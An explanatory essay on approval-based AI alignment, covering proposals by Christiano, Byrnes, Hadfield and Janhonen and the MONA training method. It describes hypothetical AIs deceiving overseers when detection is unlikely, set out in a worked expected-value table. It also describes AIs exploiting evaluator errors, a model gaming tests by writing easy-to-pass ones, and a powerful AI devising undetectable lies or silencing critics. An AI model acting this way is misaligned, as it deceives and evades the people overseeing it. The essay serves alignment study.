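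Some invented numbers show how much the difference matters. Suppose honest work earns an AI 0.6. Deception earns 1 if nobody detects it, perhaps because the AI can claim to have finished a job that it found too hard, and −5 if somebody does. With a chance of detection p,

expected approval from deceiving = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

When p is below about 6.7 per cent, this is more than 0.6, so an AI that maximises eventual approval will deceive. An AI that scores the plan itself by the evaluator's standards doesn't use p. If the evaluator would give a deceptive plan −5, the scores are as follows.

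| Chance of detection | Eventual approval expected from deceiving | Evaluator's score for the plan to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.20 | −5 |
| 10% | 0.40 | −5 |
| 5% | 0.70 | −5 |
| 1% | 0.94 | −5 |
| 0% | 1.00 | −5 |

Harsher punishment makes the first AI deceive less often but does not stop it entirely. If detected deception earned −50, the AI would still deceive whenever the chance of detection was below about 0.8 per cent.

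### Mistakes in the imagined evaluator

Hugh can't inspect every plan. Byrnes estimates that even a person going about his day considers millions of plans a year, and that an AI doing important work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. So the AI would have to rely on a learned model of Hugh, which could be wrong.

Even rare errors in the AI's model of Hugh could be serious. Suppose the model mistakes one in every 1,000 deceptive plans for excellent honest work and scores it 1. If the AI considers 1,000 deceptive plans and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The AI would choose a plan scored this way over honest work that scores 0.6. Choosing the highest-scoring plan tends to find such errors, even if the AI isn't looking for them.

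Christiano proposes making the AI's private reasoning approval-directed too. The human evaluator wouldn't approve of a search for actions that he would overrate, so the AI wouldn't carry one out. But Christiano isn't sure that anyone could build an intelligent AI without giving it internal goals of its own, which he considers perhaps the most important open question about his proposal. He also warns that developers who simply select whichever AI gets the most approval in tests have little control over what it is trying to do.

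It is also hard to teach the model what Hugh means by honesty. Demski discusses a similar problem with an AI that learns from human-labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. The AI might instead learn the category "whatever people labelled as building a bridge". More examples can't correct this, since the wrong category fits every label perfectly. If Hugh labelled a few clever lies as honest, "what Hugh labelled honest" would even fit his labels better than "honest" would.

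Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases in which nobody is there to label anything. For example, a bridge in an uninhabited world is still a bridge. This would work only if the AI could explain its concepts in terms that people understand, which is also a hard problem.

The model would also have to judge ideas that Hugh has never heard of. An AI inventing new technology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to sound incomprehensible. Hugh has no opinion about these, so his standards can't guide the work. One reader proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated Hugh could follow and check. That might help, but Wen and colleagues found that training models on approval can make their wrong answers more convincing.

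### Approval one step at a time

Nobody has built an AI that reliably predicts what a person would think after long reflection, so Christiano's full proposal remains untested. Researchers have tested a related training method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). David Lindner, one of its developers, discussed it on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the steps that led to it. These may include an early step whose only use was to make the evaluator easier to fool. MONA rewards each step separately, partly according to how useful an overseer expects it to be later. If a step leads to a later reward only by helping to fool the evaluator, that reward does not reinforce the step.

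In one of the developers' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA avoided this because the reward for passing did not reinforce the model's choice of tests.

A drawback of MONA is that an AI may miss good strategies if the overseer can't see their value. Lindner also says that the method mainly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards. It isn't aimed at a model that starts out with bad motives and hides them. A model trained with MONA could still care only about ratings and try to get a good one at every step.

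### An AI that nobody could catch

Byrnes is interested in a hypothetical future AI that, unlike today's chatbots, learns as the human brain does. He wonders whether programmers could give it something like Approval Reward, the innate reward he thinks makes people enjoy others' good opinion. The AI would take Alex's place and its human supervisor would take Hugh's. The AI would need to care about honesty and other qualities, such as loyalty and obedience.

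People like Alex show that a generally intelligent mind can judge its plans this way. But Byrnes says he has no plan for building a safe AI, and nobody can test his idea on a system that doesn't exist. Programmers would have to find the AI's concepts of human feelings, make sure it used them when it thought about people, attach rewards to them, and get it to recognise who counts as a person. An AI that counted too few things as people might treat some people as we treat bacteria, while one that counted too many might spend its resources looking after teddy bears.

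Unequal power is a bigger worry. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has an imaginary pessimist argue that approval keeps people honest because they have similar amounts of power and can catch and shame each other. Byrnes himself tends to picture being caught when he is tempted to lie. A much more intelligent AI could devise lies that people had no realistic chance of detecting. If its honesty depended on picturing being caught, it would be in the bottom row of the table. If it also wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into admiring it more.

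Byrnes's optimist replies that imagining being caught may not be the real motive for honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he is happy to contradict people in public when he is sure he is right, knowing they will think less of him. If he mainly wanted approval, contradicting people would bother him more than the lie. He concludes that he is protecting his view of himself as an honest person.

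This is one man's account of his own motives, and people are often wrong about those. He might also have learned to fear lying as a child and kept the fear in situations where lying is harmless. Byrnes thinks some virtuous motives can survive an extreme difference in power, but only if the AI's motives develop in the right way.

### Correcting an AI or leaving it alone

Programmers could try to keep an AI honest by continuing to reward honesty and punish lies, but they can punish only the lies they find. The AI would gradually learn that only the lies they can detect are bad, just as the girl with the borrowed horse learned to keep quiet when her father seldom found out.

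Another essay by Byrnes, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers stopping the corrections before the AI learns to exploit mistakes in them. The AI would then keep whatever desires it had at the time, including any wrong ones, and would have to apply them to inventions and ideas it had never met during the corrections. The essay offers no elegant solution. In his later notes, Byrnes adds that freezing an AI's reactions doesn't make them kind, since a person whose reactions never change may simply have a phobia.

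He sees a similar dilemma over an AI's values in the long run. If they can change freely, nobody can predict what it will want after centuries of new technology. If programmers fix some of them permanently, they leave no room for moral progress, and the fixed values may make little sense in a very different world. He likes neither option, but points out that humanity faces the same choice about its own future, with or without AI.

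### Two ways to become proud of honesty

Byrnes distinguishes a "person-first" route to pride in a virtue from a "desire-first" one. A child who learns about Disney princesses because older children admire that knowledge is on the person-first route, while a child who simply loves the films is on the desire-first route.

On the person-first route, an AI would become honest because Hugh admires honesty. Programmers might be able to choose Hugh as the person whose approval mattered, but they would have less control over which of his reactions the AI learned from. Suppose Hugh approves of 100 answers, 80 of them honest and 20 of them evasions he mistakes for honesty. Seeming honest to Hugh would account for all 100 approvals, and being honest for only 80. Byrnes thinks seeming honest would also be easier to learn because Hugh reacts immediately to how the AI comes across, while a hidden lie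 may not affect him until much later.

If the AI learned real honesty first, programmers could stop correcting it before it learned to fake honesty. Byrnes doubts that the AI would learn them in that order.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, and starts with an AI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things. That isn't enough by itself, because an AI that lies to everyone also benefits from understanding the world. But people who love something tend to admire others who share their enthusiasm. An AI that loved understanding might therefore admire people who explain things clearly, imagine them admiring it in return, and become proud of finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes thinks his own honesty developed roughly this way.

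Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". People could ask such an AI about the dangers of more powerful AI and hear answers they didn't like, whereas an AI that took pride in being helpful, in the usual sense, might drop an argument as soon as it annoyed somebody. Byrnes would still make the truth-seeking AI care somewhat about real people's approval, since that might encourage it to respect their wishes.

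The weakest part of this proposal is the step from wanting to find the truth to telling it. A detective may love solving cases and still lie to a suspect. Byrnes says he is unsure how this part works. He also suspects he likes the plan partly because the AI would resemble him. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, was the reader who asked Byrnes what would correct an imagined observer. Unlike the real Hugh, a dead or fictional hero can't tell Alex when he has misunderstood.

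Dai was particularly interested in people who work on philosophy and long-term strategy, where it is hard to tell good work from bad. He couldn't think of anyone there whose main motive was the imagined approval of historical or fictional characters. People in those fields seemed to want approval from other living people. He also wondered whether people who improve the world do so partly because their intelligence is limited. A developer could limit an AI's intelligence to keep it safe, but someone else would copy the design and remove the limit.

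Byrnes replied that if even a few people stick to their principles when it loses them others' approval, then a brain can work that way, and he wants to know how. He said he wasn't proposing to copy human motives directly into an AI, just as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds but built an aeroplane that didn't look like a bird. His argument is a good reason to study such people, but it doesn't answer Dai's objection, because a person can stick to a bad principle just as stubbornly.

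*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safe motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations an AI actually encounters, so they might not have to resemble human ones. An AI could then refuse to deceive people without feeling anything like pride or imagining anyone's reaction. The essay concedes that some familiar worries remain, such as an AI with long-term goals finding a harmful plan that its other principles happen to allow.

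### Learning what a community accepts

Gillian Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI should be aligned with the norms of a community rather than answer to one man, as Christiano's Arthur does. Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, thinks that what individuals consider acceptable depends heavily on what the people around them treat as acceptable. What counts as acceptable can change quickly, as it did with mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic.

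A model trained on a fixed collection of people's preferences would miss such changes. Hadfield doesn't think a written list of principles solves the problem either. The principles in a constitution, such as equal treatment, are very general, and it takes courts, judges and rules of argument to settle what they mean in a particular case. She wants AI to have what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts, as a traveller can without having memorised the local rules.

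Her main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across a room. One day a vase is in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its training didn't include vases. A worker paid a dollar a box would walk round the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She can imagine her employer taking the damage out of her wages and her neighbours thinking she is an idiot.

All these consequences depend on somebody finding out. An AI that protected vases only for these reasons might break one if it could shift the blame. Hadfield's idea of competence doesn't require that motive, because an AI could learn that the community would condemn the breakage and act on that even in private. But successful confidence tricksters also have to understand other people's norms very well, so knowing what a community condemns doesn't give an AI a reason to avoid it.

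When Hadfield gave this talk in August 2025, her laboratory was testing parts of the proposal on simulated communities of AI agents. In one project, the researchers gave an agent joining an established group a component that directed its attention to what the others punished. They were testing whether this helped the newcomer discover which authority the group followed, and whether it could learn "silly rules", arbitrary customs with no direct benefit. These rules make a good test because a newcomer can't work them out from common sense. The experiments can show whether an agent understands a group's norms, but they aren't designed to show whether it would follow them unobserved.

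*Alignment is social*, the ICML abstract for an earlier version of the talk, also proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to justify their behaviour in debates, and having juries of ordinary people oversee what models do. Training a model to give successful justifications could teach it to argue more persuasively for wrong answers, as happened in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. A jury would be harder to mislead if it also heard from someone whose job was to find flaws in the model's argument.

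One member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions would drift away from what people want as AI agents did more of the institutions' work. Hadfield replied that an AI can follow a community's rules without voting on them or sitting on its juries. She agreed that the danger was real, and said that giving companies free-speech rights had let them buy influence over American politics.

### Learning from frowns

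In *Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition* (*AI and Ethics*, 2023), Joel Janhonen proposes that AI should learn norms from the disapproval it meets. He argues that most human moral judgement is intuitive and that children respond to other people's approval long before they can reason about rules. He would build a wish to avoid disapproval into robots and other AI systems that work among people. These systems would detect disapproval in faces, voices and gestures, and gradually learn which acts cause it.

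An AI that only minimised disapproval could do so by avoiding people or silencing its critics. Janhonen therefore wants it to judge an act by how much an audience always present in its mind would approve, not by the feedback it expects. Christiano's approval-directed agents avoid trickery in much the same way. But Janhonen's audience represents a whole society, so it would share that society's prejudices.

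He acknowledges that conformity is dangerous. An AI that yielded to every sign of disapproval would give too much power to whoever was present. People who show their feelings loudly would influence it more than quiet people. A group that rewarded cruelty could teach it to be cruel, and entire societies have approved of indefensible practices.

Janhonen suggests that the wider society's likely disapproval should normally outweigh pressure from one person. This would protect the AI from a bully but might also make it ignore the customs of small communities. He would also add fixed prohibitions, for example on killing, instead of waiting for a robot to learn from its mistakes, because it may be strong enough to flip a car on its first day.

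The proposal is mostly theoretical, though researchers have tried out some of its components. Anja Austermann and Seiji Yamada built a robot that learned to recognise approval and disapproval from people's words, tone of voice and touch. This is much simpler than learning a society's values, and their work doesn't address what happens when those values are wrong. An AI that had learned this way in a slave-owning society would probably have accepted slavery, because it would have met disapproval mostly for helping slaves escape. Janhonen hopes that a more advanced AI could learn to question conventions by reasoning about them, as abolitionists did, but he leaves open whether people should ever allow it to act on its own conclusions.
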